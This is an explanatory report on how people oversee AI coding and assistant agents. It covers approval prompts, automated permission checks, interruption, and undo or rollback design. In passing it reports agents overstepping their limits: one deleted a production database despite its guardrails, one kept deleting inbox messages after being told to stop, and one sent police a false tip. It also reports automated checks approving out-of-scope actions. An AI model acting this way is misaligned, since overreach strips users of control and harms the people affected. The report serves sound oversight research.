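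But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study, recorded over 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about a website's security certificate but as many as 70.2% of Chrome's, according to Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds*. The researchers concluded that a warning's design can make a big difference.

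A malware warning appears only when the browser detects signs that a site may be harmful. An agent's permission prompt usually appears because of the type of action, whether or not anything is wrong, so users see many more prompts that are safe to approve.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Much of the evidence on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The company sees the approval rate as a sign that many users click without reviewing, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

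The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch harmful commands. Suppose 30 of 1,000 approval prompts are for harmful commands. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful commands. If fewer than 30 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves more than 97%.

Many users avoid permission prompts or don't read them carefully. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

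*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

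Developers who knew about the risks didn't check more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative of developers in general.

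These habits make approvals a poor guide to what people want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If Maya approves 20 cancellations in a row, she may just be tired, and her assistant could be wrong to take this as permission to stop asking.

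### The test with a dangerous command

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran.

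The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automated check reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

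Requiring the tester's approval in addition to the automated check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so people added almost nothing to the check in this setting.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random, and testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have worked fastest. Habituation within a session can't fully explain the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on.

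Anthropic has an interest in the result. It makes the automated check, paid for the study and published the figures while announcing the check as the new default. It also says auto mode lets users get more work done. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which gives some protection against biased counting but none against a test design that happens to favour the product.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and real errors are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command.

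Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check rejected in this study. That matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

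The study is good evidence that people can miss even an obvious danger when they are busy with a task and approving routine prompts. It is weaker evidence of how often they would miss one in their own work, or when reviewing is their main task.

### What a more informative prompt can do

Hossain and colleagues tested people whose only task was to review an agent's actions. They assigned each of 80 unpaid volunteers to one of four interfaces and asked each to approve or deny 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

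| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

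In the invoice example, the last version showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but didn't label this a violation. The improvement over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Even with the short description, people rejected 45% of the unsafe actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different tasks, and these volunteers had only 12 decisions to make, with half of the actions unsafe on average.

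The better decisions took about 17 seconds longer than those made with the short description. At 100 prompts a day, that would add about 28 minutes, so this kind of prompt is better suited to a few important actions than to every routine command.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, but this is much weaker evidence than the tester study. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

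Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If users follow that advice, manual sessions involve riskier work.

Flagging can also distort the comparison. Suppose, with invented counts, that the two modes had the same number of sessions and six in each were seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. The percentages therefore can't establish that auto mode caused less harm.

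The grading also depends on a model's judgment of what the user had asked for, and Anthropic's own automated check often gets that wrong.

### Replacing prompts with an automated check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design that replaces most permission prompts:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead without a check, as do edits to files inside the project folder. Users can also allow specific actions in advance.
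2. For other actions, a second model reads the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway it.
3. This model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case more carefully.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
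5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system returns to asking the user for approval.

The careful second look makes the check less disruptive but also less strict. In a sample of 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5%, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on an earlier version of the check than the one announced in August.

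Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this weakness independently in three products. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. Across such tasks, Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the intended limit, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84.

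These results are compatible with the 89% from the tester study, because that study used commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user had in mind. Here, 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the request or in what the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of what the agent could touch, the share of these actions that the checks wrongly approved fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%. The checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Maya could similarly tell her assistant to change only meetings she organizes and never to cancel one without asking.

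Referring difficult cases to the user works only if the user makes a good decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. In one group, an automated check handled eight harmless or necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

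Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. Participants still approved 40% of the rest, including requests to read private messages and to buy a lounge pass. They rated their control highly whichever approval system they used, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a system works.

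### Keeping human review for high-stakes changes

Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In the August announcement, it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The main reason is that a person may know things no one has written down. A developer may recognize that an old-looking folder belongs to a colleague, and Maya knows that a dull-looking meeting took weeks to arrange. The tester study doesn't measure this advantage, because the danger was in the command itself and the testers had no special knowledge of the project.

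Human review also becomes more practical when an automated check handles routine actions, because a person who sees two prompts a day can spend several minutes on each. But fewer prompts won't be enough if they still show only a raw command, because many testers missed the danger even early in a session. A prompt to approve a major change should show what the change will affect, as the more informative prompts did. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though the survey can't show that the diffs caused this.

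High stakes alone don't make people careful. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of seven types of action.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can already divide the work this way by writing rules that require approval for chosen tools in every mode, including auto mode. A sensible rule for Maya might let the assistant move her private reminders but require her approval before it sends anything to a colleague.

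### Approving a plan

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans than with individual prompts. A plan is usually in ordinary language and comes before the agent has done much work, so it's easier to read and change. But a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Anthropic's tester study planted no errors in plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch.

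A good plan can also lead to a bad action. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could edit, add and split the steps of a plan before the agent turned each step into a specific action. Maya might approve the step "tell the group about Thursday", expecting a note that Tom will be absent, but the assistant might send a cancellation instead. The step is vague enough to fit both messages, so she would also need to see the message itself.

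Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Many developers put considerable effort into planning. They broke large tasks into small pieces, questioned the agent's choices and sometimes wrote part of the code themselves to show what they wanted.

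After agreeing on a plan, however, some users treated it as an accurate record of what the agent did. One said he just looked at the plan and didn't care "what it does in between". This saves a lot of reading, but users miss any step where the agent departs from the plan.

Check-ins during the work can catch some of these departures. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous.

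A refusal needs to be clear about how much it rules out. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between denying one action and rejecting a whole approach. If Maya refuses the cancellation, the assistant might try to move the review to Friday instead. She would have to refuse that too, unless she could say that the review should stay as scheduled.

### Interrupting an agent

Interrupting an action requires no decision in advance, but the person has to be watching and stop it before the harm is done. Maya may be able to stop a task that takes several minutes, but she could hardly stop a single cancellation notice that goes to everybody at once.

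The system also has to obey the user. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A model interprets an instruction typed into a chat as it does any other text and may not follow it, so a reliable stop control has to work through the surrounding software.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Automatic approval also became more common with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

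Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since users who no longer get approval prompts have to interrupt to stop an action they would once have denied. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks that go wrong more often, and the data include only interruptions, not errors that nobody noticed.

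Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, so most objections came after the agent had responded. Objecting afterwards is often acceptable in programming, where a developer can discard a bad edit, but it would be too late if Maya's colleagues had already read the notice.

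The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents as they worked. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at its logs usually skimmed them. The developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long, which don't appear when an agent quickly and confidently does the wrong thing.

Developers found correcting an agent during a task inefficient and unreliable, so noticing a problem midway didn't always help. One said that giving the agent the right context didn't get it back on track, so she had to stop it, rewrite her instructions and start again. A person who expects to lose work by stopping has a reason to let a doubtful run finish and then check the result.

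In the later survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned stopping a risky or destructive command. Asking people what they usually do may make them sound more watchful than detailed interviews would.

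The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is why they saw little need to watch. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code lasted over 45 minutes, long enough for an early mistake to affect a lot of later work.

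## How undo works in software and in AI agents

If nobody stops an agent before it makes a mistake, users can try to undo what it did. How well that works depends on what the software recorded and how much later work builds on the mistake.

### What an undo command keeps track of

Much of the theory of undo builds on a 1984 model by Archer, Conway and Schneider. *Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, explains that the model has three lists. The user history records everything the user does, including each undo. The active script contains only the commands currently in effect, and running them from the beginning produces what is on the screen. The pending script contains commands the user has undone and could still redo.

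Suppose Maya types two words, then presses undo and redo. The user history grows by one entry each time, while the other two lists change like this:

| Maya's action | Active script | Pending script | Text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types "Thanks" | Thanks | Empty | Thanks |
| Types "Tom" | Thanks, Tom | Empty | Thanks Tom |
| Undo | Thanks | Tom | Thanks |
| Redo | Thanks, Tom | Empty | Thanks Tom |

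Mancini and colleagues prove that no realistic system can offer an undo that completely cancels whatever came just before it, including another undo, though users might expect this. Suppose Maya types either "yes" or "no" into an empty reply and then presses undo. If undo cancelled everything, the system would be in the same state in both cases. A second undo would then have to bring back "yes" in one case and "no" in the other, which is impossible from the same state. The system therefore has to keep some record that undo doesn't erase.

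In some programs, a second undo reverses the first, while in others it goes one step further back. Mancini and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced Microsoft Word users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some situations, so people who can find the button may still be unable to predict its effect.

### Undoing step 2 of 4

Software can undo a command by replaying the command history without it, or by applying an inverse operation, such as deleting text the user just inserted. It can also save a snapshot, a copy of the state before the command, and restore that. Restoring a snapshot is simple, but it resets everything the copy covers. Waghmare and Sufi point out that replacing a file with a saved version can erase a colleague's later work.

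With linear undo, which works backwards from the latest command, all of these methods normally give the same result. They can give different results with selective undo, which reverses an earlier command and keeps the later ones. Suppose Maya's assistant makes four changes to the project review:

1. It adds an agenda.
2. It moves the review from Thursday at 3 pm to Friday at 10 am.
3. It invites Priya.
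4. It moves the review to Friday at 11 am, because Priya is busy at ten.

Maya then discovers that step 2 was a mistake. Linear undo would reverse steps 4, 3 and 2, and she would have to invite Priya again. If she tries to undo only step 2, the result depends on the method:

| Method | Time of the review | Is Priya still invited? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay steps 1, 3 and 4 | Friday at 11 am | Yes |
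| Apply the inverse of step 2, setting the time back to what it was | Thursday at 3 pm | Yes |
| Restore the snapshot from before step 2 | Thursday at 3 pm | No |

The inverse operation works best here, because step 4 only made sense once the review was on Friday. But if Maya had taken step 4 herself because a client asked for Friday at eleven, the same operation would erase a deliberate decision. In both cases, the calendar contains two changes to the same field, and nothing in them shows which one she wants to keep.

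Abowd and Dix worked out when software can avoid this problem. Dix, in *Moving Between Contexts*, explains their test, which is whether the two commands commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. If doit(a, s) is the state after carrying out command a in state s, the condition is:

doit(a, doit(b, s)) = doit(b, doit(a, s))

When this holds, the software can treat the earlier command as the last one and undo it in the usual way. Step 2 commutes with step 3 because the time and the guest list are separate. It doesn't commute with step 4, because the review ends up at eleven if step 4 comes last and at ten if step 2 does. Dix lists similar conflicts in a drawing program, such as giving one shape two different colours or changing a shape and then deleting it.

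Whether two commands commute also depends on how the software records them. If the calendar had recorded step 2 as "19 hours later" and step 4 as "one hour later", the order wouldn't matter, and undoing step 2 would put the review on Thursday at 4 pm, which is consistent but isn't a time anyone chose. Dix thinks the best interpretation is arguably the one the user means, although users and designers often have different ideas of what an undo covers.

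Reordering text edits is difficult because each insertion shifts everything after it. In Dix's example, one person adds "beautiful" near the end of a sentence, and another then adds "adorable" near the beginning. If the software swaps the order of these commands without adjusting the positions, "beautiful" lands in the middle of Brian's name. To prevent this, the software has to move the insertion point for "beautiful" eight characters along, the length of "adorable".

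Abowd and Dix studied documents that several people edit at once. If Alison makes a change, Brian makes another and Alison presses undo, she probably expects to reverse her own change, not his. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, built this kind of undo into a toolkit for group editors, with checks for conflicts that may prevent an undo. Similarly, if Maya edits her calendar while her assistant is working in it, an undo command that reverses the latest change might remove her edit and leave the assistant's error in place.

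### Undo that only holds an action back

Gmail's "Undo Send" works by holding an email for a few seconds before sending it, as the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains. If the user clicks "Undo" during the delay, the message goes back to being a draft and the recipient never receives it. Once the delay is over, Gmail cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

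Delayed execution postpones an action's effect, so the designer can choose how long users have to undo it. A longer delay, however, also holds up correct messages. Once an action has taken effect, the time left to undo it depends largely on how quickly other people react, which the designer can't control. Gmail's Undo Send was off by default in 2015, according to Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web*. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* now gives a default of five seconds, which users can extend to 10, 20 or 30.

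A longer delay is worthwhile if it saves more time by catching errors than it loses through late delivery. Suppose Maya's assistant sends 100 messages, five of them wrong. As before, a missed error takes up 50 minutes and a cancellation half a minute. If extending the delay from ten seconds to ten minutes raised the share of errors she catches from 50% to 70%, she would catch one more error and save 49.5 minutes. The longer delay would then be worthwhile if late delivery lost her less than about half a minute per message. These figures are invented, and the real ones depend on how long people take to notice errors, which the section after next covers.

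A delay of a few seconds before sending may suit someone who has just written an email and spots the wrong name while clicking send. It is much less useful when an agent sends the email while its user is in a meeting. A designer could start the countdown only when the user opens the message, but nothing would go out until then, so the delay would become a confirmation step. The designer could instead vary the delay by type of message. A notice sent on Tuesday about Thursday's review can wait an hour, but a message like "I'm outside, which door?" is too urgent for that.

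### Reversing work across several applications

To carry out a single request, an agent may move a calendar event, book a room and email the guests. Each application has its own undo history, if it has one, so pressing undo in the calendar doesn't affect the emails. Developers of agents therefore combine several techniques.

A checkpoint is a snapshot taken at one point in an agent's work. It can cover the agent's memory of the task, the files it has changed, or both. Restoring only the memory makes the agent forget what it did but leaves the effects in place. A checkpoint may also restore the agent's state only approximately. The tool in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), for example, uses "good enough" checkpoints that return each agent close to its earlier state.

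A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A database can hold the changes until the user commits them, or discard them if the user aborts. *Cordon* (2026) applies this idea to agents by staging their effects before committing them. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials with files, so speed is less of a problem than the need for every application to take part. Maya's calendar and a caterer's ordering system, for example, normally have no shared way to hold their changes until she commits or aborts.

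When some changes have already taken effect, an agent can compensate for them. The usual pattern is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each an operation that compensates for it. Suppose the assistant moves the review, books a room and emails the guests, but then can't order lunch for the new time. It could work backwards by emailing a correction, cancelling the room and moving the review back.

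Each of these is a new action with its own risks. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating operation depends on permissions, can itself fail, and may not reverse every outside consequence. The assistant might have permission to book a room but not to cancel a booking.

What triggers an undo matters most when the error is silent. According to *POLAR* (2026), the system SagaLLM plans compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order when the workflow fails. Another system, STRATUS, has an undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. But if Maya's assistant misunderstands Tom, the room booking still succeeds and the emails still arrive. The software detects no failure, so recovery can't start until a person objects.

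Tools also give agents too little information about recovery. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight ways outside effects can go wrong. It finds that the standard labels in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, don't fully express any of the capabilities needed to prevent these failures.

### GoEX and checking after the fact

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's outcome than to read the code beforehand. In their system, the agent acts first, and the user then keeps or reverses the result.

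GoEX handles three kinds of action:

- For requests to online services, it looks up a matching undo action in a table. If there isn't one, it asks the language model to write one, and then records whether it worked. Developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions on it.
- For databases, it offers a choice. The model can write a reverse operation, which lets other users carry on working but may be wrong. Or the system can keep the transaction open until the user commits it, which guarantees reversal but slows things down.
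- For files, it can use a reverse operation in the same way, or save versions with Git, a widely used version-control system. Git covers only one folder and its subfolders, so GoEX confines the agent to that folder.

GoEX can test a reverse operation before relying on it. For a database, the model creates a small imitation in which GoEX runs the action and its reversal in isolation. Finding the right reversal can be difficult. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete message" isn't enough to reverse "send message", because the delete command might also need the number of messages to remove.

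For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX is designed to limit the damage by restricting the agent's access. When a user asks to send a Slack message, the agent gets her Slack credentials but not her bank credentials. This would prevent an unrelated payment, but not a Slack message to the wrong person.

Patil and colleagues accept that checking the outcome isn't always best. They say tasting a cake may tell you more than reading the recipe, but with an audit report it may be better to check the process. They also note that users often see only the later effects of an agent's actions. That is a serious problem for their approach, which relies on users noticing errors afterwards instead of approving actions beforehand. The paper includes no experiment on how well people notice these errors.

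### What coding-agent checkpoints leave out

Coding agents have put part of this idea into everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, developers who build agents with its software kit can return files to an earlier state in the session. In Anthropic's example, an agent reorganizes some code in its first turn and adds tests in its second. The user can then use linear undo to return to the point between the two turns, which keeps the reorganized code and removes the tests. Keeping the tests while reversing the reorganization would require selective undo, and the tests might not work with the old code.

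Claude Code's checkpoints cover only changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic states that they don't track files changed by bash commands, the text commands an agent runs in a terminal. If the agent edits one file with its editor and deletes another with a command, rewinding reverts the edit but doesn't restore the deleted file. Claude Almanac, a website with a copy of the documentation, adds that checkpoints also don't track changes the user makes by hand outside Claude Code.

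Terminal commands can delete, move or overwrite many files at once, and the checkpoints don't cover those changes. The checkpoints are therefore no reason to stop reviewing the commands. They also restore only files, so they can't take back a message the agent has sent.

Other products have similar limits. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* also excludes changes made through bash commands. Users can rewind the conversation, the code or both, but rewinding only the conversation could leave the agent without a record of changes that are still in the files. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, doesn't track files outside the working folder, and it removes its checkpoints when the session ends. A developer who notices an error only after that would need another backup, such as Git.

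### TaskVM's preview of what a rollback will leave behind

Most undo buttons don't show in advance what they will fail to restore. TaskVM, the prototype that *Task-State Governance* introduced in October 2026, tries to do so for agents that operate applications by clicking and typing. It shows the user what should change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently display. It also sorts each action by how far it can reverse it:

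| Type of action | Example | What happens in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Ticking a box on a form the agent hasn't submitted | TaskVM performs the opposite action |
| Compensatable | Sending a mistaken notification | TaskVM sends a cancellation message |
| Irreversible | Completing a payment | TaskVM locks the item and marks it as beyond automatic repair |

When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM builds a recovery plan from its history of completed actions. Before the user goes ahead, a dialog shows which steps TaskVM would restore and which effects it can't repair automatically.

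Maya's preview might show the review moving back to Thursday and a correction going to her colleagues. It wouldn't show that one of them had given up a train ticket, because TaskVM's plan includes only its own actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a published release. TaskVM does this for the effects it records, but it doesn't record how people react to them.

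In an automated benchmark, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 applicable trials. Two ordinary agents failed to restore it in all of their applicable trials (three for one and five for the other), but they had no restore command, so the comparison mainly confirms that having one helps. Across all 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 and 17 for the other agents. It took about 2.2 times as long as the better of those two. In a separate stress test with 18 tasks, the only failure involved rollback.

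The researchers then asked 37 people to supervise agents through both TaskVM and a chat interface. The agents' actions were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour with either interface. On seven-point scales, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people made 17 rollbacks in total with TaskVM, and two people made four in total with chat. Most of the 17 rollbacks were in tasks that didn't ask for one, so people seem to use a recovery control when they can see it.

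The study doesn't show that TaskVM helped participants recover from errors. By the end of the trials, they had made the correct intervention in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. The researchers treat this as a check on the experiment, not a result. Nobody succeeded with both interfaces. The researchers attribute this to differences in individual behaviour, but if some people were better at the task, a few should have succeeded with both. The order of the sessions or the choice of tasks may have affected the scores.

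Participants correctly answered 85% of questions about the task's state with TaskVM and 73% with chat. But only eight people answered these questions in both conditions, and the difference wasn't significant. The scenarios also required an intervention at set points, so they didn't test whether people would notice a silent error unprompted.

Fourteen participants returned to try TaskVM with a live model and their own tasks. Two asked for automatic checkpoints where the agent was likely to fail. This follow-up had no comparison group. The participants who returned had found TaskVM much less demanding than chat in the first study, while those who didn't return had found little difference on average.

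### Rollback for agents that remember

Recovery is more complicated when an agent keeps information between tasks. If a saved rule caused the error, Maya has to delete the rule as well as fix the result. Deleting the rule doesn't restore other meetings the assistant cancelled because of it, so the software needs a record of which actions were based on the rule.

Few systems in the research literature offer anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents whose behaviour depends on stored information from earlier sessions, reviewed 435 works and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The collection isn't exhaustive, and it includes benchmarks and background studies that would have little reason to offer rollback. But the survey also found that researchers had concentrated more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information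 than on how to govern it or recover when it is wrong.

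## What undo cannot restore

Undo cannot fully repair a mistake when the state it restores is incomplete, when restoring it overwrites someone's later work, or when other people have already acted on the mistake.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing a change: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Some losses that look recoverable fail one of these conditions.

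Undo can't restore deleted work if the backup it relies on has failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how the Swedish version of *The Challenge* lost a finished season in October 2026. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage, which didn't preserve the editors' months of decisions. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

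A full record of an agent's changes doesn't guarantee that the user can reverse them. A log may list every price an agent changed in a shop's catalogue, but the shopkeeper can't use it to restore the old prices if only an administrator can edit them. In a case covered in TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a Claude Code agent deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club's course platform. The owner couldn't recover the data alone, but Amazon Web Services restored it within 24 hours, after he had upgraded his account to get faster support.

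The third condition rules out exact restoration once a message has reached an outsider. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Someone can compensate by telling the police that the tip is false, but deleting the stored message wouldn't make an officer forget it or reverse anything the police had done because of it.

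With a shared document, Maya may not even be able to find out whether anyone has read the wrong version.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | What recovery would take | Everyday example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | The assistant reads Maya's calendar to find a free hour | Act |
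| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | It rewrites her private notes after saving the old version | Act, then notify her |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | It books a hotel room that she can cancel for a $20 fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | It locks her out of an account that only the IT department can reopen | Ask every time |
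| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | It emails a colleague's salary to the whole team | Never act on its own |

If an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to reverse determines its class. The classifier puts any tool it doesn't recognize into R4. The same tool can fall into different classes depending on how the agent uses it. For example, a file-editing tool changes the file when the agent saves an edit but not when it previews one.

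*Revisable by Design* similarly classes an action without an exact inverse as compensable if a further action leads to a result that is acceptable under the user's revised request. Waghmare and Sufi add the limit on cost. Without it, an agent could treat cancelling Maya's flight as compensable even if a new ticket cost ten times as much.

The classes don't measure how serious a mistake is. An email with a spelling mistake is in R4 because Tom has read it, but the mistake does no harm. A compensable action can do a lot of harm before anyone compensates for it.

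The rule for R1 also depends on Maya reading the notification and spotting the error before the saved version expires or a client acts on the new version.

### Why reversibility is hard to judge

Waghmare and Sufi used these classes to label 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, drafting the registry of labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving out two for lack of evidence about how they worked. The last column below shows how many of Sufi's ratings matched the registry.

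| Class in the registry | Tools | Share of all tools | Rated in the review | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 |
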